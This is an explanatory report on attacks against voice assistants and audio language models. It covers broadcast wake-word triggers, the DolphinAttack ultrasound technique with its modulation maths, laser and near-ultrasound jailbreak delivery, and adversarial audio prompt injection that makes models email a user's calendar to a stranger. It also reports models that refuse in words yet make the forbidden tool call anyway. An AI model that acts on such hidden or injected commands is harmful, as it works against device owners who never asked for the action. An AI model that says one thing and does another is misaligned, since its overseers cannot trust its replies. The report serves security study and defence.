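# Manipulating voice-controlled devices with hidden, urgent or threatening spoken requests

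## How a voice-controlled device turns speech into action

A voice-controlled device takes spoken requests and acts on them. Examples include smart speakers, phones, cars, some robots, and the automated systems that answer calls for banks and help desks. The software that listens and acts is called a voice assistant, and a voice assistant that serves callers for an organisation is called a voice agent. Manipulating such a device means using sound to make it do something its owner did not ask for or would not allow. An attacker does not need to steal a password or touch the device, because its microphone picks up any sound that reaches it.

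The possible gains from manipulating assistants have grown as assistants have become able to do more. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), people use Alexa+, the company's current assistant, to buy event tickets, reserve restaurant tables and book services, and for some of these services they can now pay with any method saved in their Amazon account. Alexander (2026), in *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home*, lists spoken requests to Google's home assistant that lock the doors, close the garage and preheat the oven, and questions such as what time the children got home from school. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, everyone in a home can use that assistant as soon as the household switches to it. Apple (2026) says Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant it released on 14 September 2026, searches a user's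 messages and emails, acts across apps, and writes and sends messages. In the United States, a camera mode also lets users split a bill through Apple's payment service. Voice agents now do business by telephone too, and *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three of them at bargaining with carriers.

### From the microphone to the lock

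A smart speaker listens only for its wake word until it detects it, and then starts treating sound as a request, such as a command to unlock the front door. On Alexa devices, a small program in the speaker detects the wake word, and a server then checks the same audio. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification* explains that the second check is needed because similar-sounding words such as "election", or "Alexa" spoken in an Amazon commercial, can trigger the device by mistake. If the server finds a false alarm, it tells the device to stop sending audio. Otherwise, according to Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, the device keeps sending audio until the user stops speaking or the service has identified what the user wants.

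Detecting the wake word establishes only that a sound resembled a phrase, not that a person in the room said it or meant the device to hear it. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Siri activating when somebody nearby asked "Are you serious?" And because the wake word is public knowledge, saying it doesn't show that a speaker is authorized to use the device. Makers sometimes relax even this requirement for convenience. BGR's *3 Cool New Features Your Google Home Just Received In May 2026* (2026) reports that at the end of April Google made Continued Conversation free, a feature that spares people from saying "Hey Google" before their requests.

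Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. The microphone produces a voltage, a converter samples it as numbers, and software cuts the numbers into short overlapping frames. The software uses the frequencies in each frame to estimate which words the person most probably said. As Li and colleagues point out, a speech recogniser has to even out the differences between speakers as far as possible, so that the same sentence yields the same text whoever says it. This allows a guest to use the speaker, but it also means that the text "unlock the front door" doesn't show who made the request.

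Some assistants therefore also run speaker recognition, which identifies a speaker by the sound of their voice. But Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, that identifying a speaker does not determine what that speaker is allowed to do. Even if a device recognises a seven-year-old without error, the parents may not want it to unlock the door for the child.

The assistant must then work out what the text means. Here, the action is "unlock" and the object is the lock that the household has named "front door". Language models have made this stage far more flexible. Amazon gives the example of a customer who mentions that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but has a cold-wash label, and Alexa+ picks a suitable programme from the thirty on the washing machine. Because a sentence no longer has to look like a command to set off an action, it is harder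 to list in advance the sentences that ought to raise suspicion. Interpretation checks that the request makes sense and that the home has such a lock, but not whether the request came from someone entitled to make it.

The last step is the tool call, in which the software triggers a real action. For a lock, Amazon's *Alexa.LockController Interface 3* describes how Alexa turns the spoken request into a structured message and sends it to the lock maker's software. The lock receives an instruction, not a voice, so it can't check anything about the speaker that the earlier stages missed. A designer who wants a further safeguard has to add a confirmation step here, such as a spoken yes, a PIN or an unlocked phone. The lock maker Schlage (2023) has Alexa ask for a four-digit PIN and disables unlocking after three wrong attempts. For connected cars, Amazon's *Alexa.AuthorizationController Interface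 1.0* holds back the original instruction until the carmaker's software has validated the user's credentials, then sends it on with a token as proof. Either method shows that somebody knew a secret, but others can overhear a PIN that its owner has to say aloud.

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a guess about what somebody said becomes a stored fact, a plan or an instruction ready to run. Before that point, the system can still easily revise its guess. In one of the requests on Alexander's list, the user asks for the coffee maker to be turned off, then immediately corrects that to on. An assistant that acted before hearing the correction would do no harm with a coffee maker, but it could with a door.

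The survey *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) puts the whole problem into a small formula. Let *x* be the sound and *c* the circumstances in which it arrives. From these the system estimates who spoke, *s*, and whom they were addressing, *d*. A policy *P* then looks at the requested operation *u* and returns *a*, which is 1 for "allow" and 0 for "refuse". With *s\** and *d\** for the true speaker and the true addressee, there are two verdicts to compare:

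*a* = *P*(*s*, *d*, *u*, *c*)

*a\** = *P*(*s\**, *d\**, *u*, *c*)

Security fails when *a* = 1 and *a\** = 0, meaning the system allows something its own policy would have ruled out if its estimates had been right. On a smart speaker without speaker recognition or a PIN, *s* is blank, and the policy in effect allows any request from anyone.

### Text first, or sound all the way

Voice-controlled devices process spoken requests in two ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, a language model selects an action or reply based on the text, and a synthesiser turns the reply into speech. An audio language model processes the sound without first converting it to text.

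The cascade discards prosody (the pitch, loudness, speed and emotion of speech), so the request for the door arrives as the same four words whether it is whispered, shouted or sobbed. But engineers can read what passed between the stages and find out where an error arose, as Xu and colleagues observe. Cascades can also be slow. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, the three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to respond when a tool call was involved, while two quicker ones stayed below 2.7 seconds but made more mistakes. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a prototype that predicts the tool call from the first part of the sentence and starts work before the user has finished, which cut the median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. The prototype only looked up information early. If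 a system operated a lock this way, the request would cross the commitment boundary before the speaker had finished making it.

Audio language models are quicker and more natural to talk to. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) used such models in a humanoid robot, where they detected the user's intonation and adjusted the robot's tone and pace to suit the content. Faster responses can be less accurate. In a comparison that Xu and colleagues cite, a model that issues its tool calls in a separate stream, synchronized with the speech, scored 85.56% with a delay of 0.648 seconds, while a cascade scored 91.33% with a delay of 2.77 seconds.

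A model that can detect tone may also respond to it when it should not, which creates a security problem. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) sets the standard that a safe model should recognise a harmful request and handle it safely however the speaker delivers it. Models do not reliably meet this standard. Wang, Kang and colleagues review experiments in which a change of accent, prosody or speaking style weakened a model's refusals, and others in which attackers altered the sound in ways that no transcript would show. A filter that checks only the words cannot detect those alterations. The survey also notes that most of these experiments examined the model's immediate reply and seldom whether an action followed, so they provide more evidence about what models say than about what devices do.

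A cascade is still not safe, because transcription preserves the words of an invented emergency. Some products also combine the two designs. One of the three agents in the Spanish phone negotiation study used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks directly but leaves tool calls to a separate language model. That division lets engineers put a check between hearing a request and acting on it, though how much of the speaker's tone gets through must depend on what the first model passes to the second.

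### Three kinds of manipulation, and a threat to the owner

An attacker can forge the command, so that the device takes a sound for its owner's request when the owner made none. The sound may come from a broadcast, a recording, or a signal that people in the room cannot make out. In the formula, the system has the wrong speaker or the wrong addressee. Laboratory results need some caution, because commercial products may be harder to attack. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried six published techniques on commercial systems including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby. The products resisted better than the literature had suggested, particularly when the sound had to travel through the air. However, this result concerns engineered audio and does not show that the products resist an ordinary voice saying an ordinary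 command.

An attacker can also forge the owner's consent. The owner does say yes, but the device applies that yes to an operation the owner never heard about. Speaker recognition can't prevent this because the voice is the owner's; the error is in *u*. Such attacks usually start with a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its text or audio input as if they came from its user.

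An attacker can also openly ask for something the device should refuse, using tone, urgency, claims of authority or threats to pressure the language model into complying. This is a form of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The weak point is the policy *P* itself. A fixed rule that requires a PIN gives the same result whether the speaker sounds calm or frantic, but a language model that weighs each request may not.

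The real owner may instead ask the device to open the door because somebody is standing behind them with a knife. The true speaker is the owner, the true addressee is the device, and the owner has the right to unlock the door. So *a* and *a\** are both 1, and there is no failure under the formula unless the circumstances *c* include some sign of the threat. Better speaker recognition does not help the owner here and makes the attacker more certain to succeed.

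False urgency is an invented emergency or deadline that someone uses to get a request granted without checks. For example, a stranger at the intercom falsely reports a kitchen fire on the third floor so that the building's assistant will skip the entry code. A coercive request relies on pressure or a threat instead of a right to make it, as when a caller shouts at a shop's voice agent until it grants a refund the shop doesn't owe. An extortionate demand is a coercive request in which the speaker threatens to cause a particular harm if refused, as when a caller threatens to publish another customer's address unless a bill is cancelled. Sound alone is often not enough to distinguish these from honest requests, because people reporting real fires may also be frantic, and a customer may shout for a refund that the shop does owe.

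### Measuring attacks and safeguards

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted. A safeguard can also cause false refusals, which are legitimate requests that it blocks. Either measure alone can make a bad safeguard look excellent, since a lock can achieve an attack success rate of zero by never opening, or avoid false refusals by opening for everybody.

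Take an invented door assistant and test it with 100 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests:

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeed | Attack success rate | False refusals | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 40% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Strict | 5 of 100 | 5% | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Selective | 8 of 100 | 8% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |

The strict safeguard stops slightly more attacks than the selective one but blocks many more legitimate requests. Suppose a family makes 2,000 legitimate requests a year and faces one attack. The strict safeguard would block about 600 of those requests and the selective one about 40, while the attack's chance of success would be only three percentage points lower with the strict safeguard. Most families would switch the strict safeguard off within a week, and the attack success rate would return to 40%.

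The risk also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 57% chance of getting in within ten tries (1 − 0.92¹⁰), but only about 22% within three. A limit on attempts, like the one on Schlage's PIN, can therefore help as much as a considerably better model.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. Wang, Kang and colleagues cite work in which a model refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. A tester who scored only the spoken reply would record a refusal and miss the tool call.

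## The television advertisement that woke Google Home speakers

Someone can forge a command to a smart speaker simply by saying it on television. On 12 April 2017 the hamburger chain Burger King released a 15-second advertisement in which an actor in the company's uniform complains that he has too little time to describe the ingredients of a Whopper, its best-known burger. He then says to the camera, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" "OK Google" was a wake word for Google Home, Google's smart speaker. Speakers that picked up the question from the television responded by reading out the start of Wikipedia's entry on the Whopper. Digiday's *Watch out, Burger King’s using TV spots to trigger your Google Home* pointed out that this in effect stretched a 15-second spot to 30 seconds without the company buying more airtime.

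Earlier advertisements had woken speakers by accident. In February 2017, Google's own Super Bowl commercial for Google Home set off the product in viewers' living rooms, according to user complaints that Reisinger (2017) collected. Burger King did it on purpose, and VOA reported that Google had no part in the campaign.

### Google's block and the re-dubbed versions

The advertisement stopped working about three hours after its release. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Google Home still lit up at the actor's words but then stayed silent. A person who asked the same question still got an answer, according to E-Commerce Times' *Burger King Ad Creates Whopper of a Mess for Google Home*, which attributed the change to an update on Google's servers. Google would not comment, but Burger King told the New York Times that Google had acted against the advertisement, as The Christian Science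 Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* noted.

That same night Burger King ran altered versions during two late-night talk shows. Adland's *Burger King redubs "Connected Whopper" ad, triggers Google devices again* reported at least three, one with a woman's voice and one with a high, chipmunk-like voice. A Burger King spokeswoman said the new versions "100% triggered" the speakers, but the Las Vegas Review-Journal printed no count of speakers to support her claim.

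Google never explained how its block worked, but its servers most likely recognised the specific recording used in the advertisement. People who asked the same question themselves still got an answer, and Burger King got around the block by making a new recording with a different voice.

### The Wikipedia entry

Burger King seems to have prepared Google Home's answer as well as the question. Before the advertisement appeared, somebody rewrote the first line of the Wikipedia entry, the part that Google Home read out, to praise a flame-grilled patty of pure beef without preservatives or fillers. Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017) reported that Wikipedia's volunteer editors had traced the new text to an account named "Burger King Corporation" and to a user called Fermachado123. The company's head of brand management was Fernando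 Machado, and Burger King neither confirmed nor denied that he had made the edit.

Other people soon saw that they could edit the Wikipedia entry too, and for a few hours anyone could change what the advertisement made a stranger's speaker say. A writer for the technology site The Verge altered the entry as an experiment, and a Google Home spoke the new text within minutes. Pranksters then added cyanide, toenail clippings and, in a version that Fortune (2017) quoted, a "medium-sized child" to the ingredients. The editors quickly reversed these changes and Wikipedia closed the page to further edits, so it is unclear how many households heard any of them. The Verge's experiment is better evidence than the pranks because someone heard a speaker repeat the edited text.

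Eleven editors signed an open letter asking both Burger King and The Verge to apologise. The company faced few other consequences. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King’s Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, judged the stunt outrageous but not illegal. Burger King claimed a 300 percent rise in "social conversation" about it on Twitter, and D&AD's *Google Home of The Whopper* lists nine advertising and design prizes that the association gave the campaign.

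### The dollhouse orders in San Diego

Three months earlier, a news presenter had apparently set off viewers' Amazon Echo speakers by accident. A six-year-old in Dallas had asked her family's Echo Dot, a small Amazon speaker that runs Alexa, to play dollhouse with her and get her one. A $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies arrived, according to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017). On 5 January 2017 a San Diego station reported the order, and its presenter Jim Patton said, as quoted in BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." Viewers complained to the station that their own Echo speakers had then tried to order dollhouses.

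People often retell this as a wave of unwanted purchases, but nobody has confirmed one. A month later, the fact-checking site Snopes (2017) looked for viewers who had received a dollhouse and found none. It said the broadcast might have woken some speakers, but Alexa would have asked those viewers to confirm the purchase by saying yes. That Patton said the sentence and that viewers complained is well established, but accounts of how many speakers woke, and how far any of them got with an order, depend on what viewers told the station.

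The confirmation step probably protected viewers in San Diego, since Patton's sentence could start an order but didn't include the yes needed to complete it. The same step had failed in Dallas, where, according to E-Commerce Times, the child confirmed the order herself. Requiring a spoken yes is a reasonable way to filter out stray sentences from a television, but it works poorly against a person in the room who wants the dollhouse. Gizmodo reported at the time that Amazon also said owners could switch off voice ordering, which was on by default, or protect it with a code. They could also return accidental purchases free of charge, according to the company.

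### Why the speakers obeyed

A wake word does not show who spoke it, and a television reproduces the sound well enough to set off a device. Amazon's server check for similar-sounding words does not help when the word on television really is "Alexa". In January 2017, Alexa could not tell its owner's voice from Patton's.

The two broadcasts went wrong in different ways, though. Patton was talking to his audience, so a speaker that responded had misidentified the addressee, *d* in the formula from the previous section. Burger King's actor was talking to the speakers, and they identified the addressee correctly. Their policy was to answer anyone who addressed them, so *a* and *a\** were both 1 and there is no failure under the formula. More accurate recognition would not have stopped the advertisement, so Google had to change the rule about whom or what its speakers would answer.

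The analyst Rob Enderle told E-Commerce Times that Google should probably make people choose their own wake phrase. A national advertisement could not use a private phrase, because the advertiser would not know it. Amazon has partly done this. According to its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, owners can replace "Alexa" with a word such as "Computer", "Echo" or "Ziggy". That protects them from a commercial that says "Alexa", but the alternatives are also public, so an advertiser could use one of those instead.

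### Recognising a broadcast by its fingerprint

Amazon had anticipated the problem. *Audible command filtering* (Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe, 2017), a patent that the company applied for in September 2014 and obtained twelve days after the San Diego broadcast, describes a commercial that wakes speakers across the country during a popular sporting event. Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe were concerned for Amazon's servers as well as its customers, since so many devices connecting at once could overwhelm the servers. One remedy they propose is an inaudible marker that the advertiser adds to the soundtrack so that devices ignore the commercial. This works for Amazon's own commercials, but Burger King would have had no reason to add a marker.

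The remedy Amazon deployed needs no help from the advertiser. It relies on an acoustic fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros that software computes from a recording and can compare with the fingerprint of another. Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, published before the 2019 Super Bowl, describes the method. The software divides the sound into short, overlapping stretches of time and overlapping bands of pitch, then measures the energy in each to produce a grid of numbers. For each two-by-two block of the grid, it adds and subtracts the four numbers in a fixed way and records only the sign of the result, as a one or a zero.

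Suppose the lower band measures 5 and the higher band 3 in one block, and a moment later they measure 6 and 2. The gap between the bands has grown from 2 to 4, so the software records a one. If the gap had shrunk, it would have recorded a zero. The scale is logarithmic, so turning up the television adds the same amount to all four numbers, which leaves the gaps and the fingerprint unchanged.

To compare two fingerprints, the software calculates the share of bits that differ, called the bit error rate. Two separate utterances of "Alexa" differ in about 50% of their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Two copies of one recording differ in far fewer, even after a television and a noisy room have distorted one of them. Noise raises the error rate, so the software needs a longer stretch of sound to confirm a match. For example, if a real match differs in 35% of its bits and the bits are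 treated as coin tosses, unrelated sounds would come that close by chance about 13% of the time with 20 bits, but less than once in 10,000 times with 200 bits.

Amazon applies the method in stages:

1. When most Echo speakers detect "Alexa", they compare the sound with a small stored set of fingerprints, generally from commercials that Amazon expects to be on the air. The speaker's processor can't handle many more. If one matches, the speaker does not wake.
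2. Otherwise the sound goes to Amazon's servers, which compare it with a much larger library of known broadcasts and can also use the words after "Alexa".
3. To find broadcasts that nobody told Amazon about, the servers compare the request with a fraction of the other requests arriving at about the same time. If it matches requests from at least two other customers, they treat it as a broadcast.
4. The servers keep a small store of fingerprints they have discovered in this way, so they can recognise a later showing even when few homes hear it at once.

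If only the server finds the match, the speaker has already woken, and it quickly and quietly turns itself off again. That resembles what reporters saw Google Home do on the afternoon of 12 April 2017. The third stage would also work well against Burger King's re-dubbing. A new voice doesn't match a stored fingerprint, but a national television commercial plays the same new voice in thousands of homes, so their requests match one another.

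### What fingerprints miss

In an account that Fortune (2018) published, Amazon said that audio fingerprints made during an unexpected broadcast can prevent 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding. If a programme reached a million Echo speakers, between 100,000 and 200,000 would still respond. That would be a serious problem if the request unlocked a door, though not if it only asked for the ingredients of a hamburger. Some devices probably still respond because Amazon's servers need matching requests from three homes before they can act, and they compare each request with only a fraction of the others.

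Amazon built the system to stop mass false alarms, and it does little against an attacker who targets one household. If somebody plays a recording in a single home, the recording is in no library and no other customer's speaker picks it up, so the servers treat it like any other request. The same is true of a neighbour shouting through an open window, or a command inaudible to people in the room and aimed at one device.

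A device could instead try to tell a loudspeaker from a living person, which would not require a second home. VentureBeat described Amazon research in which software learned the frequency characteristics of different kinds of sound. The software also used slight differences in when a sound reaches each of an Echo's microphones, which helps it distinguish a moving source, such as a person, from a stationary one. Training on 311 hours of volunteers' recordings improved the recognition of media audio by 8 to 37 percent, depending on the type of sound. These figures are improvements over an earlier system, so they don't show how many recordings would still get through.

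### Broadcast triggers today

The best-documented incidents are still from 2017, and it is unclear how often broadcasts set off devices in 2025 and 2026. In Amazon's Super Bowl commercial for Alexa+ in February 2026, the actor Elsa Pataky talks to the assistant. MediaPost's *Amazon Twists AI Phobia In Super Bowl Ad* does not mention any speakers waking in response. But audio fingerprinting is easiest in a case like this, because Amazon had the soundtrack in advance, so the example is weak evidence about commercials from companies that want the speakers to wake.

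The weakness behind the incidents remains because devices still wake to a sound pattern that anyone can broadcast. Half of US internet households own a smart speaker or smart display, according to Parks Associates research that Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported in August.

Some newer features let speech from a television trigger a device without the wake word. Amazon Science's *How Alexa knows when you're talking to her* describes Follow-up Mode, in which a customer can ask a second question without repeating "Alexa". During that time the device has to work out whether a voice is addressing it or coming from the television. Google's Continued Conversation also removes the need to repeat the wake word. The server checks that Amazon described in 2019 covered requests that start with a wake word, so a sentence from the television during a follow-up would have to be caught by judging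 whether it sounds like something a person would say to the device.

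## Commands that people in the room cannot hear

People who saw the Burger King advertisement could hear what had set off their speakers. Four months later, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, showed how to give a voice assistant a command that nobody in the room would notice. They turned spoken commands into ultrasound, which is above the upper limit of human hearing (about 20 kHz), and played it to 16 models of phone, tablet, computer, watch, smart speaker and car. Nearly all of them recognised the commands word for word, including an Amazon Echo that the researchers told to open the back door.

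### How a microphone picks up ultrasound

A voice-controlled device filters the microphone's signal to remove frequencies too high for speech, then converts the signal into numbers. The filter removes ultrasound but doesn't block a command sent that way, because the microphone has already produced a copy of the command at frequencies the filter lets through.

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound reaching it. A real one adds a small term proportional to the square of the sound. With *x* for the sound,

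voltage = *Ax* + *Bx*²

where *B* is much smaller than *A*. With ordinary speech, the squared term only adds slight distortion. With ultrasound it makes the attack possible, because squaring a sound creates new frequencies.

The attacker starts with a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the speech, much as an AM radio station does with a radio wave. To keep the algebra short, let the "speech" be a single tone *m* = cos(2π*ft*), and let the carrier have the much higher frequency *F*:

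*x* = (1 + *m*) cos(2π*Ft*)

Because cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, the squared term is

*Bx*² = ½*B*(1 + *m*)² + ½*B*(1 + *m*)² cos(4π*Ft*)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, so the filter removes it, together with the ultrasound in *Ax*. The first part no longer contains the carrier. Multiplying it out gives

½*B*(1 + 2*m* + *m*²) = ¾*B* + *B* cos(2π*ft*) + ¼*B* cos(4π*ft*)

The constant ¾*B* makes no sound. The next term is the original tone, which the speech recogniser receives as if somebody had played it aloud. The last term is a fainter tone at twice the frequency, a by-product that can help expose the attack.

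For example, a 1 kHz tone on a 30 kHz carrier produces three frequencies in the air, 29, 30 and 31 kHz, all too high for people to hear. Squaring produces their sums and differences. The filter removes the sums, which lie between 58 and 62 kHz, and leaves the differences, 1 kHz and 2 kHz, which are well within the range of speech.

Real speech mixes many tones, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a whole word. They measured how distorted recordings of "Hey" were compared with the original, using a score where speech recognisers can usually handle anything below 8. The word scored 3.1 when they played it aloud. When they sent it as ultrasound, it scored 7.6, a poor but usable result.

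### Distance, noise and equipment

The attack's range varied by device. An iPhone 4s recognised commands from 175 cm away and the Echo from 165 cm, but an iPhone 6s had to be within 4 cm. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time against office noise, but only 30% of the time against street noise. These tests used laboratory equipment. A portable version, built from a phone and less than $3 worth of parts, reached 27 cm.

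Siri was supposed to wake only for its owner's voice, but in 2017 this was weak protection against attackers. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it.

An attacker can't extend the range just by turning up the volume, because loudspeakers have a squared term too, and a loud one starts to produce an audible copy of the command. *Inaudible voice commands* (2018), a summary of later research, describes how researchers got around this by dividing the signal among several loudspeakers, each quiet enough to avoid producing that copy. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) gives the range of such an array as 7.6 metres against Alexa and Google Now, an earlier Google assistant. In parallel work, Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports attacks that succeeded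 every time with an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time with an Echo at 2 metres. An attacker could therefore work from across a room, but would first have to get the equipment into the room.

In *Light Commands* (2019), Sugawara and colleagues sent commands to voice assistants using light instead of sound. They varied the brightness of a laser in step with a spoken command and aimed it at a microphone, which responded as it would to a voice. This worked on devices running Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant from up to 110 metres away, and from another building through a window. The laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so moving a smart speaker out of view of the window gives good protection.

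In 2023, another group used loudspeakers that people already own instead of special equipment. Its technique, NUIT, uses near-ultrasound, which is around the upper limit of hearing but can still be played by ordinary loudspeakers. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), a YouTube video can carry the commands, so the victim's own laptop or phone plays them. Dark Reading's *Hey, Siri* reports that the researchers tested 17 devices and had to imitate the owner's voice only for those with Siri.

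### Sirens' Whisper and assistants built on language models

A short command can still work when the sound is poor, but a jailbreak usually takes several sentences, and losing a few words may spoil it. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) made near-ultrasound accurate enough for these longer messages. They measured how loudspeakers and microphones distort the signal and altered it in advance to compensate. With background noise of 50 to 60 decibels, a transcription service got only about two to four words in a hundred wrong.

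In this scenario, the attacker plays the signal through an ordinary loudspeaker near the victim or hides it in something the victim plays. The attacker can't inspect the target model, so they have to develop the wording on an open model and hope it also works on the target. They get one attempt, which has to last less than a minute.

Ling and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests on each model, usually recording with an iPhone 14 Pro from one metre away in a quiet room. In the best of several set-ups, the commercial model GLM-4-Air answered 94% of the requests instead of refusing, while DeepSeek and Grok-4 each answered 78%. Two audio language models differed widely, with GLM-4-Voice answering 98% and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 58%. Moving the loudspeaker from one metre to four reduced Grok-4's figure only from 78% to 76%. Turning it 90 degrees away from the microphone reduced the figure to 70%.

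Hiding the requests in near-ultrasound seems to have done little to reduce their success. When Ling and colleagues developed the wording on the open model Llama 3.1 and tested it on the same model, 93% of the requests succeeded as typed text and 96% as near-ultrasound. The success rate of an older jailbreak method, which adds strings of meaningless text, fell from 59% to 2% because the strings aren't preserved when they are spoken and transcribed. These figures therefore mainly measure how readily the models answer the requests, while the near-ultrasound is a way to deliver them unnoticed.

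The experiments also did not show that the method can hijack a smart speaker. For GLM-4-Air, DeepSeek and Grok-4, the researchers passed the recording through a separate transcription service and gave the model the text. They did not test Siri, Alexa or Google's assistant, and no attack had to get past a wake word or trigger a tool call. Someone who only wants a forbidden answer can type the request on their own computer. An attacker would use somebody else's device to make it do something, such as send a message from the owner's account. Ling and colleagues argue that their method could deliver such commands too, which is plausible given how accurately it delivered long prompts, but they did not measure this.

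The evidence that people don't notice the sound is better. Ling and colleagues played 32 volunteers a background recording with and without the hidden signal, then asked which of the two a third recording matched. Depending on the background, the volunteers were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, as they would be if they were guessing. But the youngest volunteer was 21, so the test doesn't show whether children would hear the signal. It extends below 20 kHz, and Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies just below that limit because children can hear them.

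### Stopping ultrasonic commands

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues found one in the iPhone 6 Plus, which recognised none of their commands and woke only when the loudspeaker was 2 cm away. But the newer iPhone 7 Plus recognised commands from 18 cm, and the iPhone 14 Pro in Ling and colleagues' tests came out in 2022. Phone makers evidently have not made such microphones standard.

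For devices with ordinary microphones, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding a circuit before the filter. It would detect speech carried on ultrasound, work out the audible copy the microphone made of it, and subtract that copy. Normal speech has no matching ultrasound, so it would be unaffected. This defence would also need new hardware, and they did not report testing it.

Software can look for traces of the squaring instead. In the worked example, the copy of the tone came with a second tone at twice its frequency, and speech put through the same process carries similar by-products. Zhang and colleagues trained a program on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", half of them sent as ultrasound, and it then classified 14 new ones correctly. But only seven of these were attacks, and a detector that catches two attacks in three would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. All the recordings also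 used the same phrase and synthetic voices. Sirens' Whisper may be harder to detect this way, because correcting the distortion in advance could also remove some of the traces.

Another way to detect the attack is to compare the speech with the ultrasound that carried it, since the two rise and fall together. Ling and colleagues examined three recording devices and found that this could work on only one, a Redmi Note 12 phone. The iPhone and a Hikvision microphone let the command through but filtered out the near-ultrasound before it reached the recording, so there was nothing to compare the speech with.

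A device with several microphones can detect an ultrasonic command because ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, so the command's strength differs more from one microphone to the next than a voice's would. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) reported more than 99% accuracy for this method in *EarArray*, using two microphone arrays they had designed for the purpose. Ling and colleagues object that such methods often need special hardware. A smart speaker already has several microphones, so the method suits it better than a phone, but the method would still have to work with the microphone spacing the maker chose.

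A cascade converts an ultrasonic command into ordinary text, so a filter that blocks a harmful typed request can also block the same request sent by ultrasound. The filter can't help with "open the back door", because the words themselves are harmless.

### Instructions inside ordinary recordings

An attacker can also hide an instruction in music or speech that everyone in the room hears. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented this form of prompt injection at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. In their scenario, a user gives an audio language model a recording, perhaps a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify. The attacker has altered the recording without knowing what the user will ask.

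These recordings contain no hidden speech, unlike a DolphinAttack signal, which contains real speech that the microphone recovers. Chen and colleagues choose the reply they want from the model, such as the opening of a tool call. Software then adjusts the recording in thousands of small steps, each of which makes that reply more probable. A penalty keeps the changes close to a natural echo, so the result sounds like the same recording made in a slightly different room. Once the model begins the chosen reply, it tends to continue and carry out the action as though the user had asked for it.

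To choose each step, the software has to calculate how a tiny change in the sound would affect the model's reply. This is difficult with models that first convert sound into tokens, replacing each short stretch of sound with the closest entry in a fixed list, much as rounding replaces 3.2 with 3. Changing 3.2 to 3.3 doesn't change the rounded number, so the software can't tell whether the change helped. Chen and colleagues solved this by calculating each step as if the model used a weighted mixture of nearby entries, which does shift with small changes. The model itself still used the single closest entry, as it normally would.

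The size of the list affected how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, worked between 15% and 42% of the time, depending on the type of attack. Two other models that turn sound into tokens have more than 16,300 each and gave little protection.

The user's request can also interfere with an attack. Language models give each part of their input a weight, called attention, when they generate a word. Chen and colleagues found that attacks failed when the request drew attention away from the altered recording. They therefore optimised each recording to work with many different requests and added a penalty for low attention to the recording. In tests on one model, recordings optimised for a single request worked with 18% to 65% of new requests, while those optimised for many worked with at least 77%.

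Across 13 open models, the average attack success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. Goals included making the model search the web, download a file, email the user's calendar to a stranger, or say that it could not hear anything. The calendar attack succeeded 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, from the French company Mistral. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. This confirmation step was more effective than several of the safeguards that the researchers tested, although nobody had added it as a defence.

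### From open models to commercial ones

Chen and colleagues needed full access to a model to alter a recording for it. So to attack commercial services, they prepared recordings on open models and sent them to three related models that Microsoft and Mistral offer online. Attempts to trigger an unauthorised tool call succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's model, 65% on the smaller of Mistral's two models, and 41% on the larger, which shares the part that processes sound but has a different language model. Attempts to make Mistral's larger model pass on an exact web link succeeded only 14% of the time.

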